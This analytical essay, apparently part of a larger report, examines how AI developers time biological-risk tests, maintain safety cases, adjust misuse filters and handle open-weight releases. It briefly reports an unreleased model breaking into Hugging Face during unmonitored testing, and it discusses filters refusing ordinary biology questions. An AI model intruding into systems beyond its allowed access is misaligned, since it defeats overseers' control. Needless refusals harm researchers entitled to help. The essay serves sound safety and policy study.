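When a company revises its safety policy, outsiders find it hard to tell a reasonable correction from a weakened commitment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. They found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions. Vague wording also helps companies legally, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and vague commitments are hard to violate.

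### A worked example of a safety margin

A safety margin is the gap between the level that triggers action and the level thought dangerous. Suppose a test has a warning level of 40 points and a danger level of 60, and models gain 4 points a month. A model that has just reached the warning level is then five months from the danger level.

In the worst case, a model reaches 40 points just after a test has started, so that test misses it. The developer has to wait for the next test to start, then for its result, and then for any safeguards that are not ready. All of this must fit into five months. The longest safe interval between the starts of two tests is therefore

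(danger level − warning level) ÷ monthly growth − months to test − months to build safeguards

If a test takes two months and building safeguards takes two more, the interval between the starts of tests is 20 ÷ 4 − 2 − 2 = 1 month, so the developer would always have two tests under way at once. If the safeguards are ready in advance, the interval can be three months, and a single team could run the tests one after another.

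| Growth per month | Time from warning to danger | Longest interval, safeguards not built | Longest interval, safeguards ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 5 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 8 points | 2.5 months | Impossible | 2 weeks |

If growth doubles, a developer without safeguards would be a month and a half late even if it started a new test every day. A developer with safeguards ready would have to start a two-month test every two weeks. Lowering the warning level to 20 points would restore the five months and allow the old schedule, but it would also raise more false alarms. A developer with safeguards ready could also switch to a benchmark that took two weeks, which would allow two months between tests even at the doubled pace.

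By the same calculation, two trials a year need benchmarks in between. Six months between trials plus two months to run the trial makes eight months, or 32 points at the slower pace. Without those benchmarks, the warning level would have to be 28 points, even if safeguards were ready.

Measurement errors also reduce the margin. If weak elicitation makes a model score 4 points too low, the developer loses a month. A developer with safeguards ready would then have two months until the next test instead of three, and one that still had to build them would have no time to spare.

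Real models also improve in jumps. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each scores 24 points more than the last. One model could score 39, just below the warning level of 40, and the next could score 63, above the danger level of 60. No schedule for testing released models would give a warning, because none of them scored between the two levels. To get a warning, the developer has to make the gap between the levels larger than the biggest jump it expects, or test unfinished versions during training.

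To address the timing problem, Righetti proposes building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Recent filters for dangerous biology and chemistry probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Early use also lets developers find and fix cases where a filter blocks legitimate science. A company that builds its filter in an emergency would have to do this afterwards.

Tests under Anthropic's first policy were supposed to leave a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective computation before a model became dangerous, and a fourfold increase triggered the next test. At the ninefold yearly pace, a sixfold increase takes almost ten months and a fourfold increase about seven and a half, which would have left a little over two months for testing and building safeguards. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because evaluators could not yet predict with confidence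 how large a margin they needed. It also acknowledged that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the margin.

The worked example has the same weakness, because it treats the danger level as known, and nobody knows it for any biology benchmark. An assessor can still use the calculation to check a schedule. If a company tests twice a year and needs four months to test and respond, it is assuming that its models are at least ten months from the danger level, and it should be able to explain why.

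### Safety cases that lapse

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments, which are that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm itself. The first is the easiest to make for a weak model but the most likely to fail as models improve.

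Its writer can state in advance what would end it. Suppose that a developer had used the Active Site trial to argue that mid-2025 models could not help novices much. The argument could have included conditions like these:

| What the argument assumes | When it lapses |
|---|---|
| Models are about as capable as those in the trial | A new model scores five points higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, or solves a problem that held the novices back |
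| Users are about as skilled as the novices | A year has passed since the trial |
| Models have no important new tools | A developer connects one to biological design software or a laboratory robot |
| Outsiders cannot train the models further | Somebody publishes or steals the parameters |

These conditions are only illustrative, but later scores show how the first would have worked. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had scored 43.8%, so the argument would have lapsed once another model reached 48.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 came close in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 passed that level in April 2026, so the argument would have lapsed no later than two months after Righetti's account appeared.

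Once the argument lapses, the developer must run a new test or make a different argument, usually that its safeguards are strong enough. Deciding this in advance is useful because a developer about to release a model has an interest in concluding that its old result still applies.

Somebody also has to check the conditions. A short list of numbered claims makes this easier, because a reader can see which claim a new finding undermines. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this format for the risk that its models act against their developers' intentions, and an argument about biological risk could do the same. One limitation the report lists is that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

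### Models in use before release

A company's employees may use a model for weeks or months before the public can, so a test that starts at public release may be late. In the meantime, an employee could misuse the model or an outsider could steal it, and the company would have lost time it could have used to build safeguards.

OpenAI had this kind of problem with hacking when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Without monitoring, OpenAI lacked the protection it would most need if its estimate was wrong. It then paused part of its training for two weeks. It also began monitoring all training and tests in which models above a certain capability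 use tools, which adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run them.

OpenAI then assessed another unreleased model, Astra, more than once. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra had reached that threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. If OpenAI had relied on one early test, it would have had to make its release decision without knowing whether Astra had reached the threshold.

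In biology, an unreleased model poses less direct danger because it cannot make a virus during a computer test, and far fewer people can use it than a public product. The stronger reason to test it early is the extra time. If employees use a model for three months before release, testers have three months instead of a few weeks. That is enough for thorough expert red-teaming and perhaps a small laboratory study.

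Anthropic's current policy does not require a published biological analysis while a model is used only internally. The policy commits Anthropic to analysing an internal model within 30 days of finding that it poses significantly greater risks, but this covers only risks from misaligned AI or automated research. The separate analysis for biological weapons depends on public release. Anthropic may well test internal models for biological risk anyway, but outsiders cannot count on seeing the results.

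This gap matters more when companies hold models back. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. During such a pause, employees may use increasingly capable models without triggering tests tied to public release.

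One remedy is to give outside evaluators earlier access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include placing evaluators inside AI companies, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. In his earlier essay, he called for them to have access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with that access could notice a jump in biological ability before release, if someone asks them to look for it.

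### Safeguards also change after release

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of how models respond to a fixed set of 542 biology prompts, which specialists wrote and sorted by risk. One score measures how many hazardous prompts a model refuses and the other how many harmless or borderline prompts it answers, so a good safeguard scores high on both.

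| Model | Score | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous prompts refused | 46% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | Hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless or borderline prompts answered | 37.3% | 56.7% |

The share of hazardous prompts that got past Grok 4.7's safeguards rose from 11.5% to about 20% between early October and early November 2026. The share for Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly halved between two earlier tests. The results for most other models hardly changed during the period.

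Claude Opus 5.5's score changed in the week between 29 October and 5 November, when the model began answering many more legitimate questions while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Anthropic wrote a few days later that it had been reducing the number of harmless requests its filters blocked, which fits SecureBio's result.

In all three cases, SecureBio linked the change to filters outside the model. A company can adjust these filters without training a new model or changing the model's name, so retesting only when capability changes would miss the adjustment. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to review and approve its strongest safeguards again at least once a year. It now promises to report noteworthy changes, generally in its next risk report, which could be months away. SecureBio's tests are quick enough to repeat every week or two, and they don't depend on company announcements.

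These scores measure how a model responds to fixed prompts, not to an attacker who keeps rewording a request. A stable score therefore cannot show that a safeguard still works against new ways around it. A large fall is more informative because it means that even plain requests now get through.

### When developers can relax restrictions

Safeguards have drawbacks, especially for biologists whose ordinary questions they block. The evidence needed to relax a restriction depends on how much the developer wants to change.

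Narrowing a filter that blocks harmless questions requires the least retesting. The developer has to show that the new version answers more legitimate prompts and still refuses as many hazardous ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did both in SecureBio's tests. Red-teamers should also attack the new version, since a narrower filter may be easier to bypass.

A developer can also relax a restriction for only some users. SecureBio's middle category contains risky topics that its specialists think verified researchers should be able to discuss. The important evidence here is whether the checks on users keep out impostors, and whether the developer would notice if someone began using an approved account strangely.

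Removing a restriction because the model seems too weak to be dangerous requires much stronger evidence than a null result. The developer needs an equivalence test, with the largest acceptable uplift set in advance. The study should use the current model without safeguards and participants at least as skilled as the attackers the developer is worried about.

A year without incidents is poor evidence that safeguards can be relaxed. If removing a filter raised the yearly chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1%, there would still be a 99% chance of no attack in the first year.

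Whatever the evidence, a developer can limit the damage from a mistake by relaxing restrictions in stages and deciding beforehand which result would lead it to restore them. Permission to relax restrictions should also lapse when a more capable model arrives. Otherwise the new model will have a looser filter based on evidence from a weaker model.

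## Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

In May and July 2025, Anthropic and then OpenAI released models with stronger safeguards against biological misuse, although neither company had shown that its model could help a novice make a weapon. The models did well enough on tests that the companies could no longer rule this out.

When tests cannot rule out that a model is dangerous, a developer's response depends on where its policy puts the burden of proof. If the policy requires strong safeguards only once tests show that a model is dangerous, the developer can release the model without them. Anthropic had chosen a stricter rule, which required strong safeguards until tests showed that a model was well short of dangerous. When it announced its decision, Anthropic explained that its higher standard also covered models it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

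### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous leading model, was far enough below the threshold for ordinary safeguards to be sufficient, but had improved on tasks related to weapons. Anthropic decided then to prepare stronger protections for its next leading model, whether or not they turned out to be necessary. It wanted them ready in time and expected real use to reveal faults that could not be found otherwise.

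Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus. Some outside experts told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic assessed at about the same time, improved less and did not come near the threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not found that the model crossed the threshold and was still investigating. It did conclude that Opus 4 didn't need the next, even stricter level of protection.

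The main new safeguard was a set of separate AI models that check what users ask and what Opus 4 answers. They block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic mostly wanted to prevent long, repeated help with a whole project. The experts it consulted thought a model would add most of its risk this way, and much less by supplying single facts that anyone could look up.

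Two months later, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). The product could search the web, combine many sources and operate a browser by itself.

The test results were mixed. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, and specialists who tried to design new threats with it found no significant help beyond existing resources. SecureBio found it roughly as capable as o3 on most tasks, but better on questions that required thorough searching. It answered four of ten such questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually failed, so this comparison probably exaggerates ChatGPT Agent's lead.

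OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers moving between fields. An inexperienced user would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and some of its mistakes could set even a partly trained person back by months.

OpenAI acted because its previous models had been close to the threshold, and it believed that recent gains, though each looked minor, could together push a model past it. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm but thought that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers.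 When OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month, it gave the same reason in almost the same words.

Anthropic responded to a jump between two models, while OpenAI responded to a series of small gains. A developer that acts only on jumps would never have reacted to OpenAI's evidence, however large the total gain became.

The Active Site trial later gave novices both companies' leading models without the filters, and found no large effect on their laboratory work. The 2025 safeguards therefore probably prevented less misuse by novices than the companies had feared possible. But the result came out about nine months after Anthropic's decision. A developer that waited for it would have gone without the safeguards while most forecasters expected the models to help novices much more than they did.

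### How the companies describe their newest models

OpenAI has become more definite about the High threshold. It used to describe the classification as a precaution taken without definitive evidence. In 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in biology, and wrote that the model's results on biology tests "met our threshold for High capability" but fell below the threshold for Critical. That statement is about test results, however, and no published trial has shown that such a model enabled novices to complete a laboratory project.

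Anthropic's wording has moved in the same direction. In June 2026, it wrote that it treated Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, its term for significant help with known weapons. In its September summary for Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it judged the model to have these capabilities.

The uncertainty now concerns a higher threshold, CB-2, which covers new weapons. Anthropic judged that neither model had crossed it, but held the September judgement "with some uncertainty". Anthropic said in its August risk report that it had revised the definition of CB-2 during the summer, so the June and September judgements may not refer to exactly the same threshold.

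The most recent judgement concerns Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about how new or important an idea was. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

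Mowshowitz agrees with this conclusion but asks what result would have led to a different one. This gap is serious because, if nobody has said in advance which score would meet the threshold, a developer can interpret every modest gain as falling short. The judgement also depends heavily on people, which makes it hard to repeat for every model. In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that Anthropic relied mainly on exercises run by humans, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from May.

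Anthropic has also described the same risk with different degrees of confidence. Fable is the public version of Mythos, with the same underlying model and stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, states that the company's assessments "show" that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor. A month later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) stated only that the company could no longer be certain that today's models would not meaningfully help sophisticated users with dangerous research. Quoting either statement alone would give an incomplete account of the company's view.

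For hacking, by contrast, OpenAI has stated plainly that a model reached its highest threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testers can watch a model break into a computer, but it would be unethical to watch it help someone make a new weapon, so they may never get such direct evidence for the higher biology threshold.

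### The argument for acting before proof

The argument for precaution has three premises: safeguards take months to build, evidence of danger arrives late, and the harm could be very large. If all three are true, a developer that waits for proof may learn that its model is dangerous when it is already in use and the safeguards are not ready. Each premise has support but can also be disputed.

**Safeguards take months to build.** Anthropic began preparing its 2025 safeguards one model before it used them. Even adjusting its existing biology filter after launching Fable 5 took several weeks, during which Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, collected comments from experts, produced new training examples and retrained it.

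The objection is that early safeguards are crude and block legitimate research. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to Opus 5, a less capable model. It knew this would frustrate biologists. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

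*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, describes what such filters are like for users. In September 2026, the two researchers asked several models to explain how a laboratory method removes human material from patient samples so that the microbes in them can be studied. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist who wrote the question, graded their answers between 60% and 85%. Claude had also refused basic questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

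This was only one question, and the grader knew the subject but seems to have been aware of which model wrote each answer. It still clearly shows a downside without an obvious benefit, since the question was ordinary and free models answered it well. SecureBio's first tests of Opus 5.5 had shown the same problem on a larger scale.

A developer can reduce this burden by building a safeguard early and switching it on later, which METR treats as separate decisions. If the safeguard is a filter, the developer could run it in the meantime without letting it block anything, and count how often it would have stopped legitimate work. This test would not reveal every fault, because attackers have no reason to probe a filter that never blocks them.

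**Good evidence of danger arrives late.** Laboratory trials take months, and waiting for an actual attack would be terrible. But a company that acts sooner has to rely on weak evidence. Almost nothing can be ruled out completely. For example, no study has ruled out that a new search engine or a better textbook would help an attacker, and nobody thinks this is a reason to restrict them.

Being unable to rule out a danger is too weak a reason to act by itself. A developer also needs some positive evidence that the danger has become more likely. In 2025, Anthropic had the jump in test results and the reports of its outside experts, and OpenAI had its experts' view that ChatGPT Agent could substantially help people with some training. This evidence justified filtering a narrow range of requests, but it would not have justified withholding help with biology from everyone for years.

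An epidemic could kill millions of people, while a mistaken refusal usually delays a researcher. This difference is the main reason to accept many false alarms, but it could also keep restrictions in place indefinitely. If the possible harm is large enough, a developer can always ask for one more study before lifting a restriction, and benchmarks that models have saturated can no longer show that those models lack dangerous capabilities.

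When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025, it said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. In September 2026 it wrote that tests clearly showed Opus 4 was well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user. That result doesn't settle the original question, which was about people with basic training.

In August 2026, however, Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's filter so that about 85% fewer biology-related requests were diverted to Opus 5 in its own testing. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Anthropic kept blocking requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

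Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that biomedical research organisations can apply for vetted access to Mythos. This is better than a filter that treats everyone alike, because the model can help a known laboratory with work that would be worrying from an anonymous account. Vetted access helps less if students, small companies or scientists in poorer countries cannot pass the checks.

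### What precaution might be worth

A rough calculation can show what is at stake. The example with invented weights gave a yearly outbreak risk of 0.41%, compared with 0.3% for someone who simply assumes that the next trial will be another null result. If an outbreak costs $1 trillion, one of the cut-offs in the survey behind those figures, the extra 0.11 percentage points cost an average of

0.0011 × $1 trillion = $1.1 billion a year

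Safeguards that removed half of this extra risk would be worth up to $550 million a year, before subtracting their cost. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected extra loss per year | Value of safeguards per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.1 billion | $550 million |
| Alarming trial results are less likely (weights of 95%, 4% and 1%) | $260 million | $130 million |
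| The outbreak costs $10 trillion | $11 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Safeguards remove a tenth of the extra risk | $1.1 billion | $110 million |

Changing one invented number can therefore move the answer from $110 million to $5.5 billion, a factor of fifty.

The cost of blocked research is just as uncertain, but we can calculate a break-even point. Suppose an hour of a biologist's time is worth $50. Then $550 million pays for 11 million hours, or about 73 hours a year for each of the 150,000 biology PhDs in Righetti's estimates. If filters took half an hour a week from each of them, the lost time would be worth about $195 million a year. At that cost, the safeguards would be worth having in the original example but not in the version where alarming trial results are less likely.

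This leaves out the developer's own spending, other users' lost time, and any treatment delayed because a model would not help with the research, though one such delay could outweigh all the lost hours. It may also understate the benefit of safeguards, because it counts only the extra risk that a person misses by assuming another null result, and not the risk within the original 0.3%, which safeguards might also reduce.

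The calculation shows which disagreements matter, though it doesn't determine whether a company should act. Two people who agree on the test results may still reach opposite decisions because one thinks filters stop half of the misuse and the other thinks attackers would use a different model.

### Open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's parameters gives up most of the options discussed so far. Others can also train the model not to refuse, so the relevant capabilities are those the model would have without refusals.

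Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al.) describes this work. For biology, OpenAI let the model browse the web and trained it on tasks related to creating threats. It then compared the resulting model with the open and closed models available at the time.

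Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Testing a version of the model that was deliberately made more dangerous is much more informative than testing the version the company publishes. But anyone with a copy can apply better training methods or connect it to better tools years later, and the model could then become more dangerous than the worst version OpenAI could produce in 2025. The original study cannot cover those later changes.

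The comparison with o3 was also less reassuring than it sounds. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High and described its previous models as already on the cusp, so a model weaker than o3 could still be fairly close to the threshold. OpenAI could also add filters to o3 at any time, but not to copies of gpt-oss that others had downloaded.

By contrast, the claim that gpt-oss made little difference compared with other open-weight models becomes easier to defend over time. As stronger models appear, gpt-oss adds less to what an attacker could get elsewhere. The claim does not cover those stronger models, which need their own tests.

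The risk an open release adds depends on how soon someone else would have published an equally capable model. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.1 percentage points. If a similar model would have appeared six months later anyway, the release adds about 0.05 percentage points in total. If nothing similar would have appeared for ten years, it adds about one percentage point.

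This reasoning is sound for one developer but causes problems when every developer follows it. If each compares its model only with the best one already published, every release may seem to add little while the ability available to everyone keeps rising. A fixed limit on ability would avoid this, but developers would first have to agree on what level is dangerous.

In December 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. Since Opus 4 came out in May 2025, models without Anthropic's filters have almost certainly reached the general level of ability that prompted its precaution. Particular models could still fall short in biology if their developers left dangerous material out of the training data. Good answers to Constantinides and Quick's harmless question do not show that open-weight models can help with a weapon.

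The lag also limits how long safeguards on a closed model protect anyone. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months and attackers switch to it, safeguards worth $550 million a year are worth about $275 million in total. Those six months may still be valuable if governments and companies use them to improve other defences, such as the screening of DNA orders, but much less so if everyone treats the safeguards as a permanent solution.

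### What observed misuse adds

Tests show what help a model could give, but not whether anyone wants it. Anthropic's September 2026 report offers some evidence on this, describing five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Some of the work could have made viruses more dangerous, and some concerned toxins, mostly with medical aims. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

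The safeguards had very different effects in these cases. One researcher worked with Claude for weeks, but the filters kept the risky work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical. The filters did not stop another user from drafting an entire grant application with Opus 5 in about an hour, and they let most of the toxin research through. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were professionals working on something else.

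The cases support the view that trained people deserve more attention than they have received in laboratory trials. They also show that filters alone cannot solve the problem, because someone developing a painkiller and someone developing a poison can make the same request, and a skilled user will not reveal the purpose. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes that check who users are.

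The report is much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so we cannot use them to estimate how common such use is. A separate check of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But that check covered only activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions, so it was least likely to include the people who hide best.

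The report also cannot show uplift, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude, and Anthropic's estimates of how much Claude helped are its own judgements. Anthropic does not present the five cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat. The cases involved working scientists, so they give no reason to revise the Active Site result for novices. None involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so they also don't show that Mythos would be safe if the same scientists used it.

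Outsiders cannot check the details, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the people involved. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary on the cases, Gounder (2026) points out that the company acted voluntarily and that there are "no legal guardrails". Anthropic knew of no other company that had published evidence of this kind. The lack of reports from other companies is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses their models in the same way.
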